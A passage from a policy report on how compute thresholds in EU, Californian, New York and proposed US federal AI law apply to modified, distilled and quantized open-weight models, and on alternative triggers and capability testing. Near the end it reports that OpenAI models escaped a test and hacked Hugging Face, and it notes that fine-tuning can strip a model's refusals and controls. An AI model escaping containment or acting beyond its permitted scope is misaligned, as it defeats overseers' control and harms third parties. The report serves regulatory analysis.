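| Training of earlier weights that the developer merges or starts from | Training a teacher model for distillation |
| | Research and failed experiments that only teach the staff something |

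If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. The exception for public data exists because generated text that is already public may be impossible to tell apart from the rest of the web. On its face, the exception also lets a developer lower its compute total by publishing the data.

Recital 111 counts only compute used before deployment, but under the guidelines, providers should keep tracking compute for as long as the model is in use. A provider that releases a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later trains it with another 1.5 × 10^24 would cross the threshold and have to notify the Commission. The guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so the original's risk assessment covers an official 4-bit version. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle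 what the Act means.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, how well the model adapts to new tasks, and how many people and businesses use it. The Commission could use this power to regulate a small model that had become much more capable with little extra training. It can also change the threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware, without a new act of parliament.

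Providers of open-source models are exempt from writing technical documentation for regulators and other companies and from appointing an EU representative, provided the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model for free. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Licences that require a separate agreement above a certain number of users, such as Meta's for Llama 3.1, do not qualify. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

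Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a recall, which would not affect downloaded copies. Providers of models on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1-405B, have until August 2027 to comply.

### The one-third rule

The AI Act does not specify when someone who changes another company's model becomes its provider. The Commission's answer is that the change must significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, it uses compute:

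training compute of the modification > 1/3 × training compute of the original model

The compute threshold for becoming the provider of a modified model rises with the original model's training compute, and training a larger model on the same data takes more operations. The threshold is about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP for LLaMA 7B and about 1.3 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1-405B. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. Muennighoff and colleagues would have needed almost 100,000 times as much compute to become the provider of the Qwen model they trained to reason.

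Some modifiers cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute. The guidelines then substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold:

- 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk
- 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not

The fallback can be much stricter than the normal rule. For a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the normal threshold is a third of that, or 2 × 10^24, but a modifier who cannot find out the training compute must use a threshold 60 times lower. Models are therefore legally riskier to build on when their developers keep training details secret.

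A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the changes and the new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess the risks. The Commission justifies this in its guidelines on the grounds that the original provider could not reasonably foresee the effects of so large a change. This implies that the original provider should try to foresee the effects of smaller changes, which account for nearly all modifications.

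The rule is weakest for small changes with large effects, such as training away a model's refusals, which may raise its risk considerably with a tiny fraction of the compute. The European Commission could still treat someone who does this as a provider, because compute is only an indicative criterion and the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment. That seems unlikely in practice, since the Commission describes the one-third figure in its published answers to common questions as a high threshold that will spare the vast majority of developers.

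A chain of modifiers can also fall outside the rules. If three companies in turn each add 30 percent of the original model's compute, they nearly double the total, but none of them reaches the one-third threshold. The guidelines give no method for adding their compute together. Many volunteers are outside the rules regardless of compute, because the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether free or paid.

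The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test today and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. It may revise the figure as companies use more compute to modify models.

### American thresholds since 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report their safety tests, who owned the weights and how they protected them. The order did not specify whether later fine-tuning counted toward the total. It was revoked in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed rules.

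California's legislature had meanwhile passed SB 1047, which dealt with modification in much more detail. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. A fine-tuned version of such a model became a new covered model, with its own responsible developer, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

Below that threshold, SB 1047 called the altered version a "derivative" and would have required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Exact copies and copies combined with other software were also derivatives. The original developer's duty would therefore have covered a 4-bit version made by a volunteer. Developers of open models objected that they could not control what strangers did with their models. The final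 text partly met this objection by applying the shutdown requirement only to copies the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

For a model trained with 10^26 operations, SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold was 3 × 10^25 operations, close to the EU's 3.3 × 10^25. The thresholds diverge for larger models because SB 1047's was fixed, while the EU's rises with the original model's training compute. For a model the size of xAI's Grok-3, someone could use five times SB 1047's threshold before becoming a provider under the EU rule.

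A year later California enacted SB 53, which dropped derivatives. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Unlike the EU's recital, this definition does not limit the total to compute used before deployment.

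Any frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law has no exemption for open weights, and making a model available for others to modify or copy counts as deploying it. But so far, no open-weight model with a published compute estimate has reached 10^26 operations, so the law has mattered mainly to companies that keep their weights private.

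New York went further on distillation. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. Lawmakers gave the distilled model the same legal status as the frontier model instead of adding the two models' operations together, and they set the minimum cost to protect small projects.

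Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reports that in December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the act's text with verbatim language from SB 53, which has no distillation clause. The change would remove New York's clause, but that clause would not have covered DeepSeek's distilled models anyway, because R1 took far less than 10^26 operations to train and producing the 32-billion-parameter student cost about $13,000 on top of the existing models.

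AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states with frontier AI laws, California, New York and Illinois, and describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Whose compute counts after a stranger's changes

If a company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated start-up trains it with another 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. That exceeds California's threshold, although neither party exceeded it alone.

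Under SB 53 the company has no new duties, because the definition adds only the developer's own modifications to the total. The start-up's duties are less clear. Its version seems to be a frontier model, since the total includes the original training run. But the statute defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the definition of a frontier model. Read literally, that excludes the start-up, which used only a fifth of the threshold, so its version would be a frontier model without a frontier developer. A court could instead read the phrase to include the original run, because the definition of a frontier model does. The start-up would then have duties after a fairly modest amount of training.

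EU rules are clearer in this case. The company's model was already above 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, so the company has the duties that come with systemic risk. The start-up added 22 percent of the original training compute, less than the one-third threshold, so the start-up does not become a provider.

SB 1047 would not have covered either party, since the original model was below 10^26. If the original had been above that threshold, the company would have remained responsible for the start-up's version. This approach gives a publisher a strong reason to consider later changes before release, but it also makes the publisher responsible for changes made by people it has never met. SB 53 and the EU guidelines protect publishers from this, but they leave nobody with specific duties for many modified versions.

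### Federal bills up to December 2026

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but members have introduced several bills. One from 2025 used a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. A threshold this hard to change would quickly become outdated if training became more efficient.

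Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Its definition is close to SB 53's, with the same threshold and the same reference to modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) is broader and includes "any subsequent substantial modification" in the total, with no mention of who makes it. Training by a third party would not count toward the original developer's total under the bill's wording, but it might under the summary's.

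The July version had three levels of duty, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes:

| Developer | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Also $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Published safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large | Also $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside body |

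The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, included a revenue threshold for frontier developers. A well-funded laboratory with no sales could have fallen below it. The July bill removed revenue from the lowest level, so it would have covered a group that published a very large model for free. *Congress moves at tech pace* also asked the sponsors to let officials lower the compute threshold, which the July text only let them raise. Officials who can only raise the threshold can't adjust it for later efficiency gains, which call for a lower one.

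Some of the bill's provisions would work poorly for open weights. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order could stop a company's own service but not the copies on other people's machines. Companies would also have to report unauthorized access to model weights, but these reports would no longer provide a warning once anyone may download the weights.

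Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- **FRONTIER**, in its revised form, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Independent organizations would check the models.
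- **MONITOR**, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require a licence. A developer could not release an advanced model without approval.
- **SAFE AI** would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three to address the pace of development directly. It would let regulators limit how fast companies increase capabilities or what resources they put into a new model. The sponsors gave no compute threshold when they released the outline on 19 November. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the bill's subject only as frontier models and states that the bill will adapt as the technology changes.

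For open weights, the timing of the tests matters more than the number in the definition. MONITOR and SAFE AI would both have the government intervene before release, its last chance to keep weights out of circulation. Modified versions raise a separate problem, because the thousands of people who adapt models could not comply if every fine-tuned copy of a licensed model needed its own approval, but without such a requirement a single approval would have to cover everything later made from the weights. SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and a publisher of weights would want to know whether "their models" includes copies altered by strangers. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

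Anthropic wrote its own draft bill, which *Politico* published in October. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, criticized it for treating models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks argued that this would eventually draw in much smaller companies. A threshold at that level would also cover the open-weight model Llama 3.1-405B, which none of the 10^26 rules cover.

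Safety advocates had a different objection, that the draft would let the government block a model only if it risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage (*Anthropic to put forward AI safety law*, The Brussels Times, 2026). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic agreed to revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The draft was therefore not the stricter bill despite its lower compute threshold, because it gave the government weaker powers over models that crossed the threshold.

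### Four cases under EU and Californian law

The table shows how the EU and Californian rules apply to four kinds of modification, assuming a company makes each change and offers the result commercially in both places.

| Case | Added training compute | Duties in the EU | Duties in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1-405B | None | None for the company that makes the copy. Meta keeps its duties for the original. | None for anyone, since the original is below 10^26 |
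| Faster software for running the same model | None | None for the software's developer | None |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 32B | About 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.06% of the original | None for DeepSeek as a modifier. Alibaba keeps its duties for the base model. | None, with a total of about 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Cursor's Composer 2 | About 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or three times the original | Cursor becomes a provider and probably has to notify the Commission of systemic risk | None, with a total of about 2.3 × 10^25 |

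Only the last case creates a new duty for anyone, and the figures for it are rough. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on about 30 trillion tokens, which gives 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. If that was a quarter of Composer 2's total, as Cursor's vice president estimated, the total would be about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Cursor's share would then be about nine times the one-third threshold, so it would still exceed the threshold even if the estimate of that share were several times too high.

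Composer 2 also shows that modification can move a model into the systemic-risk class. Kimi K2.5 was below 10^25 FLOP by this estimate. Because the EU counts the compute used to train any weights a developer starts from, Cursor has to add Moonshot AI's compute to its own, and the sum is more than twice the threshold. Cursor could argue that a model trained for programming lacks the general capabilities of the most advanced models, but it would have to persuade the Commission.

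In the distillation case, DeepSeek could leave out the compute used to generate its examples because, for models without systemic risk, the EU's one-third test counts only compute that directly changes the weights. Including that compute would not have changed the result, since the total added would still be only about 0.3 percent of the original model's compute.

If a company released an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, it would be the first open-weight developer regulated by California. It would have to produce a transparency report and report incidents. People who then quantized the model or wrote faster software for it would still have no obligations, because they would not have trained it.

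### Compute that the thresholds miss

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, 2025) examines techniques that save training compute while preserving or improving a model's capabilities. It focuses on fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding them, and using more compute at inference. A developer could use any of these to build a model as capable as a regulated one without crossing the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that lawmakers close these loopholes. Each one poses a different drafting problem.

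A count of operations does not measure how much fine-tuning improves a model. If a developer fine-tunes a model trained with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP using another 1 percent of that compute, the EU total rises to about 9.6 × 10^24. This is still below the threshold, even if the model now performs some tasks as well as one trained with five times the compute. A law could instead multiply the total by this factor, known as the compute-equivalent gain. But the factor varies greatly from one test to another, so lawmakers would have to choose the test, and developers would have good reason to dispute the choice.

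When a developer uses one model to train another, lawmakers could add the teacher's training compute to the student's. Every student of a very large teacher would then exceed the threshold, even one small enough to run on a phone. The student's developer also may not know the teacher's training compute, because companies with private models rarely publish it. New York's original clause avoided both problems by relying on the teacher's legal status and a minimum cost. However, that minimum would have exempted cheap students, and developers use distillation largely because of its low cost.

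Expansion means adding layers to a trained model or widening it, then continuing its training. The EU guidelines count the compute used to train the earlier weights, and SB 53 does the same for a "preceding foundation model", so a developer cannot leave the earlier run out of the total. That total can still be lower than the compute needed to train an equally capable model from scratch.

Inference compute is the hardest to count toward the total because it is used after training, often on someone else's machine. Lawmakers could lower the training threshold to allow for the gain they expect from longer reasoning, but the law would then cover many more models. A tenfold allowance would lower the EU's threshold to 10^24 FLOP and cover Qwen2.5-32B, which fits on a gaming card at 4 bits. Lawmakers could also place duties on companies or people who supply large amounts of inference. A cloud company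 can measure how much its customers use, but nobody keeps such records for a model running on a private computer.

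## Whether training compute still identifies the models that matter

Since the law leaves so much out of its count, training compute may no longer identify the models that need scrutiny. For published weights, the case against compute thresholds rests on three premises:

1. After release, people can make a model more capable without adding to the compute the law counts.
2. The gain can be large enough to bring the model level with models above the threshold.
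3. Legal duties depend only on the count.

If all three are true, a model can become as dangerous as a regulated one without anyone having to assess it.

A model's ability can rise without any increase in its counted compute. Muennighoff and colleagues used about a millionth of the EU's compute threshold to train a Qwen model to reason, and neither EU nor Californian law would have added that compute to Alibaba's total. Tools, better prompts and longer answers can improve a model without any training. Only further training on the scale of Cursor's Composer 2 is counted.

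The size of the gain depends on the task. On difficult science questions, further training brought Qwen2.5-32B to about the level of the best closed models from five months earlier. Longer reasoning helped little on questions that depend on remembered facts. Quantization and faster software don't support this premise, because they don't change a model's peak capability.

The claim that duties depend only on the compute count is more accurate for California than for the EU. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, and the ban on "nudification" apps has no compute threshold. The argument is strongest against a law that covers models only through a compute threshold.

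### Efficiency gained before release

Much of the published criticism concerns how developers get more out of each operation before release, rather than post-release optimization. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarizes an essay by Sara Hooker, who led the research lab at Cohere, a language model developer. Hooker argues that cleaner data, better designs and fine-tuning can raise capability without more pre-training, and that risk also depends on the training data, safety work and where people use the model. Cohere adds that a threshold above all existing models diverts attention from harms that are already happening. That point has weakened in the EU, where the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, since Epoch AI had counted 33 models at or above that level by mid-2025.

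Some of Hooker's evidence compares models by size rather than training compute. By the six-operations formula, Meta's Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice as much as BLOOM, an older open model with 176 billion parameters but little training text. A small model that beats BLOOM may therefore do so because it used more training compute. Falcon 180B is a better example because it took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Llama 3 8B, which outperformed it seven months later.

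Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* explains why such cases keep appearing. Most banks want to grow even though American law regulates larger banks more strictly. AI developers, however, already try to use less compute because it costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind divide the trouble into three problems:

- **Operations differ in value.** OpenAI's o1-high solved 95 percent of a set of hard mathematics problems, against about 50 percent for GPT-4o. The compute for its reasoning training would have changed almost nothing if OpenAI had spent it on more pre-training.
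- **Some compute goes uncounted.** It includes the training of teacher models and of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic text took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. The EU counts that kind of work, but the revoked American order did not.
- **Products do more than models.** OpenAI's o3 scores much higher when it can use tools, and Anthropic's Claude Code turns a general model into a far better programmer.

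Only the last of these is mainly about what happens after release. The other two describe how developers build models, although a company that modifies published weights can use the same methods. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind note that lawmakers could keep up with more efficient pre-training by adjusting the threshold from time to time. They doubt that this is enough now, because the training process itself is changing. When the AI Act was drafted, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute. By 2025, the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months.

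They still consider training compute useful because a regulator only needs to know which models to examine, and the most capable ones will probably keep coming from developers that spend near the most.

### A small model that thinks for longer

Longer inference is a harder problem for thresholds because it needs no further training by anyone. The philosopher Toby Ord proposes a rule of thumb for its effect. Each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training:

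equivalent training compute = training compute × (increase in inference)^0.7

The formula gives 6 × 10^26 FLOP for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference. That is 60 times the EU threshold and close to the 10^27 that *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) uses as an illustration.

Few models can make use of that much inference compute. Ord points out that many ways of adding it reach a plateau, after which more compute brings no improvement. Muennighoff and colleagues reached a plateau after making their model continue its reasoning about six times. Developers have been raising these plateaus quickly. OpenAI showed o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, but this required research and training, and someone who downloads an older model does not get the same ability without further work.

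Inference also takes time on the user's own hardware. A gaming card that generates 100 tokens per second needs 10 seconds for a 1,000-token answer. An answer 10,000 times as long, generated as a single sequence, would take about 28 hours. Ord therefore expects open-weight models to become less useful, and less dangerous, if their best performance requires a great deal of inference. A day's wait for each message would make it impractical to send a million scam messages, but someone looking for a single software flaw might accept that delay.

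Post-release optimization lowers the cost of inference. If faster software cuts that cost by a factor of 2.5, a user with a fixed budget can run 2.5 times as much inference. By Ord's formula, this has the same effect as multiplying training compute by 1.9, until the gains from more inference level off.

Ord sees a serious difficulty in counting inference compute toward the legal threshold. The same model file would be above the threshold for one user and below it for another, so the law would regulate uses instead of models. He suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 32B would be above it, and that model runs on a gaming graphics card.

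### A first filter

Heim and Koessler concede much of this, but they would use the threshold only to pick out models for testing. The tests would then determine what precautions a model needs, so the threshold can be crude as long as it rarely misses a dangerous model.

They would even leave fine-tuning out of the count, because the research linking compute to performance is about pre-training, fine-tuning adds little to the total, and too many people fine-tune the same model for measuring each case to be practical. This makes the count simpler but means it can't detect later gains. The filter then has to rely on a safety margin, or on later gains being small compared with the growth of training compute.

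That hope is reasonable for some models. Heim and Koessler estimate that post-training enhancements are equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. Training compute grows about fourfold a year, so the enhancements equal 14 to 26 months of growth. They cannot plausibly close a gap of several model generations. Even with a 20-fold gain, LLaMA 7B would be equivalent to only 8 × 10^23 FLOP, about one-twelfth of the EU threshold.

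The argument is weak for models just below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a fivefold gain would put it above the threshold, at 1.7 × 10^25. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen2.5-32B would also cross it with the same gain. These models have been among the most capable available to download, and the ones people most wanted to improve.

The defence fails more clearly for harms that need only moderate ability and many users. Even a threshold 20 times lower than the EU's would be six times the higher estimate of the training compute for Stable Diffusion, which people used to make sexual images of real people. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models are dangerous and leave them partly to other laws. They think most rules on AI should not depend on training compute. The filter was therefore never meant for such cases, and a government that has no other rules has no protection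 against them.

Computer security lies somewhere in between. Turning a published Firefox fix into a working attack takes a fairly strong model, but GLM-5.3 did it for about $1,000 each time, and the damage depends on how many people try. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users to catch widely used models. A company can count the customers of its own service, but downloaded weights leave only download figures. Nobody can tell from R1's 10.9 million downloads how many people ran the model or what they did with it.

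### Dividing the threshold by the expected gain

A safety margin in compute is easy to calculate:

adjusted threshold = 10^25 ÷ expected compute-equivalent gain

A gain of 5 would lower the threshold to 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and a gain of 20 would lower it to 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The table lists some of the open-weight models that each reduction would add.

| Expected gain | Threshold (FLOP) | Models added at this step |
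|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 × 10^24 | Kimi K2.5, Falcon 180B, Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick |
| 20 | 5 × 10^23 | Llama 3 8B, LLaMA 65B |

The smaller margin would cover several leading open-weight models of 2025 and early 2026. The larger margin would also cover a model that runs on an ordinary laptop and another that newer small models have long since surpassed.

The total number of models is harder to estimate. GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10^25 FLOP, in March 2023, and 33 models had passed it by mid-2025, about 27 months later. If training compute grew fourfold a year, developers would have first passed 2 × 10^24 FLOP about 14 months before GPT-4, and 5 × 10^23 about 26 months before. Assuming the number of models above each threshold followed the same growth pattern after the first one, steady growth would put about 50 models above 2 × 10^24 and 65 above 5 × 10^23 by mid-2025.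 Exponential growth would put about 200 and 950 above them. The range for the 5 × 10^23 threshold is too wide to plan a regulator's staffing around, and all of these numbers will have risen since.

A single factor also fits most tasks badly. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, the same set of tools improved arithmetic as much as increasing training compute more than 20-fold would, but did not improve translation. Epoch AI's estimates of the factor for reasoning training range from 1 to 100. A regulator worried about biology would need the factor for biology, which nobody has measured well.

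Many of these gains were also measured on models that had received little other improvement. A model released in 2026 has usually been trained to reason and use tools, so it already has part of the gain. Dividing by 20 again would count that part twice. No factor represents the loss of safeguards, which can make a model more dangerous without changing its test scores.

The margin for post-release modification does not account for more efficient training. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year. At that rate, efficiency gains in new models would offset a margin of 5 in about eight months and a margin of 20 in about 16 months. Regulators would therefore have to revise the threshold even if nobody modified a published model.

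### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

In late 2026 the debate shifted to efficiency gains made before release. On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them considerably less. They included models that had advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports McCandlish's reasoning that many recent gains came from better algorithms and that a threshold of 10^26 alone can miss highly capable models.

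In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter noted that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Companies usually keep these numbers secret, so the same may be true of other developers, or Anthropic may be unusually efficient, as it believes it is.

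Anthropic's models were below the 10^26 FLOP threshold when they were released, which is a serious problem for SB 53 and the other rules that use that threshold. Volunteers working on downloaded weights did not cause this problem, but it does affect open-weight models indirectly. If a company can train a frontier model with less than 10^26 FLOP, other developers may in time publish weights of similar ability without reaching California's threshold.

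Anthropic had already proposed a lower line. In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June, Anthropic (2026) recommended covering developers that meet two conditions:

- they develop models that require more than 10^25 FLOP to train
- they earn more than $500 million a year from AI, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development

A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. The framework also raises the possibility of a later threshold based on capability, in case dangerous models become cheaper to train. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

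David Sacks objected to the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP on 30 November, a few days before McCandlish's disclosure. He argued that it is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He also argued that large companies could absorb the cost of such rules more easily than small ones.

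Sacks has a point about a threshold based on compute alone, because a well-funded start-up could cross 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of that much training at about $7 million in 2024, and chips have become cheaper since. But Anthropic's framework would exempt a start-up that stays below both financial limits. The figure of 10^27 also makes the gap look larger than it is for many strong models. Most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, and they may not have exceeded 10^25.

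The financial test creates a separate gap for open-weight models, because a published model is equally dangerous however much money its publisher has. If Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on as much text as Kimi K2.5, about 30 trillion tokens, it used roughly 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The model would then meet Anthropic's compute test, but whether any duties applied would depend on the company's finances.

Earlier in the year, OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, but California said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 compute threshold. Compute may not be the whole explanation, because SB 53 treats loss of control of a model as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured, so a lower compute threshold might not have made this incident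 reportable.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The law also requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions. *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (California Department of Technology) sets out criteria that favour definitions a developer can apply early and simply and outsiders can verify. Compute does well on all of these criteria, which helps explain why it remains in use despite so much criticism.

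### What else could trigger duties

A government can adjust a compute threshold instead of dropping it, but people disagree about whether to raise or lower it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically, while Anthropic wants the threshold in American law lowered to 10^25. According to Hyperdimensional, a threshold that rises with the frontier covers only the largest companies, and smaller ones soon reach the same abilities below it. A fixed threshold eventually covers much of the industry. The right direction depends on whether the law is meant to identify the most advanced models or all models above a fixed level of danger.

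**Effective compute** adjusts training compute for better methods. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and methods four times as efficient as those of a chosen reference year would count as 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler consider this a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure, because it requires establishing how much more efficient the methods are.

Pre-training loss directly reflects gains in training efficiency, which compute alone may miss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers agree on limits based partly on loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from his data that OpenAI's loss on a fixed set of its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,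 quotes a METR employee who prefers loss to compute as a basis for limits because so much of the acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

Pre-training loss misses most of what people do to a model after pre-training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Developers could also manipulate the loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) observes that one could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would have a higher loss on ordinary text than its abilities suggest. When a base model's weights are published, a regulator can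 measure its loss on a secret text without relying on the developer.

A **capability trigger** is based on what a model can do, regardless of how it gained those abilities. It could cover an improved 32-billion-parameter model that falls below every compute threshold. But regulators can't apply it until the model exists, and the result depends on how much effort testers put into drawing out the model's abilities.

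**Duties on large companies** do not require measuring the model. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that would cover any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. A company that trained more efficiently would still be covered unless it also spent less. The bill would cover Anthropic's models regardless of their training compute, but not a small group that publishes an improved version of someone else's weights.

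| Trigger | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute threshold | Efficient new models | Large gains from little training | Many low-risk models to review |
| Effective compute or loss | Efficient pre-training | Reasoning training, tools, long inference | Agreeing on a common measure |
| Capability | Dangerous abilities from any source | Abilities that testers fail to draw out | Thorough tests of each model |
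| Company size | Everything large developers build | Small publishers and volunteers | Little, since accounts already exist |
| Controls on use | Misuse through a service or rented chips | Models on private machines | Monitoring, and users' privacy |

**Controls on use** apply when someone runs a model. A provider can check who its customers are, watch for suspicious requests, and refuse or cut off users. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 such controls and found that the technology behind 15 of them is already in commercial products. The controls work against ordinary users when the provider cooperates, but none was adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

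Ansari's ratings are for large commercial providers, and he notes that providers' controls are less effective when people run open-weight models on their own machines. Fine-tuning also removes the controls built into a model. Controls outside the model, such as a cloud company's checks on the people who rent its chips, can remain in place.

Whether those outside controls reach a user depends on how much hardware the model needs, which post-release optimization keeps reducing. Even when compressed to about 2.5 bits per weight, Kimi K3 needs at least a server with eight data-centre chips, so most people who want to run it have to rent one, and the company that owns the server can ask who they are. A 4-bit model with 32 billion parameters can run on a gaming card, so someone who owns one can use the model without renting a server or identifying themselves to anyone.

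## Testing for dangerous capabilities before publishing weights

The decision to publish the weights is the developer's last effective control over a model that can run on a home computer. Some developers base that decision partly on tests of whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, usually with biological weapons or cyberattacks. But testers can only measure the model as it is at the time of testing, and the people who download it may keep improving it for years.

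### How a capability test works

A typical test has four steps:

1. The developer describes a threat, including who the attacker is, what help they need, and how much ability would be dangerous.
2. Testers choose tasks that stand in for the hard parts. In biology these are mostly harmless, such as spotting a mistake in a laboratory procedure. In computer security they include hacking puzzles and attacks on simulated networks.
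3. Testers get the model to perform as well as it can and run it on the tasks.
4. They compare its scores with those of human experts and other models, and judge whether it has reached the danger level.

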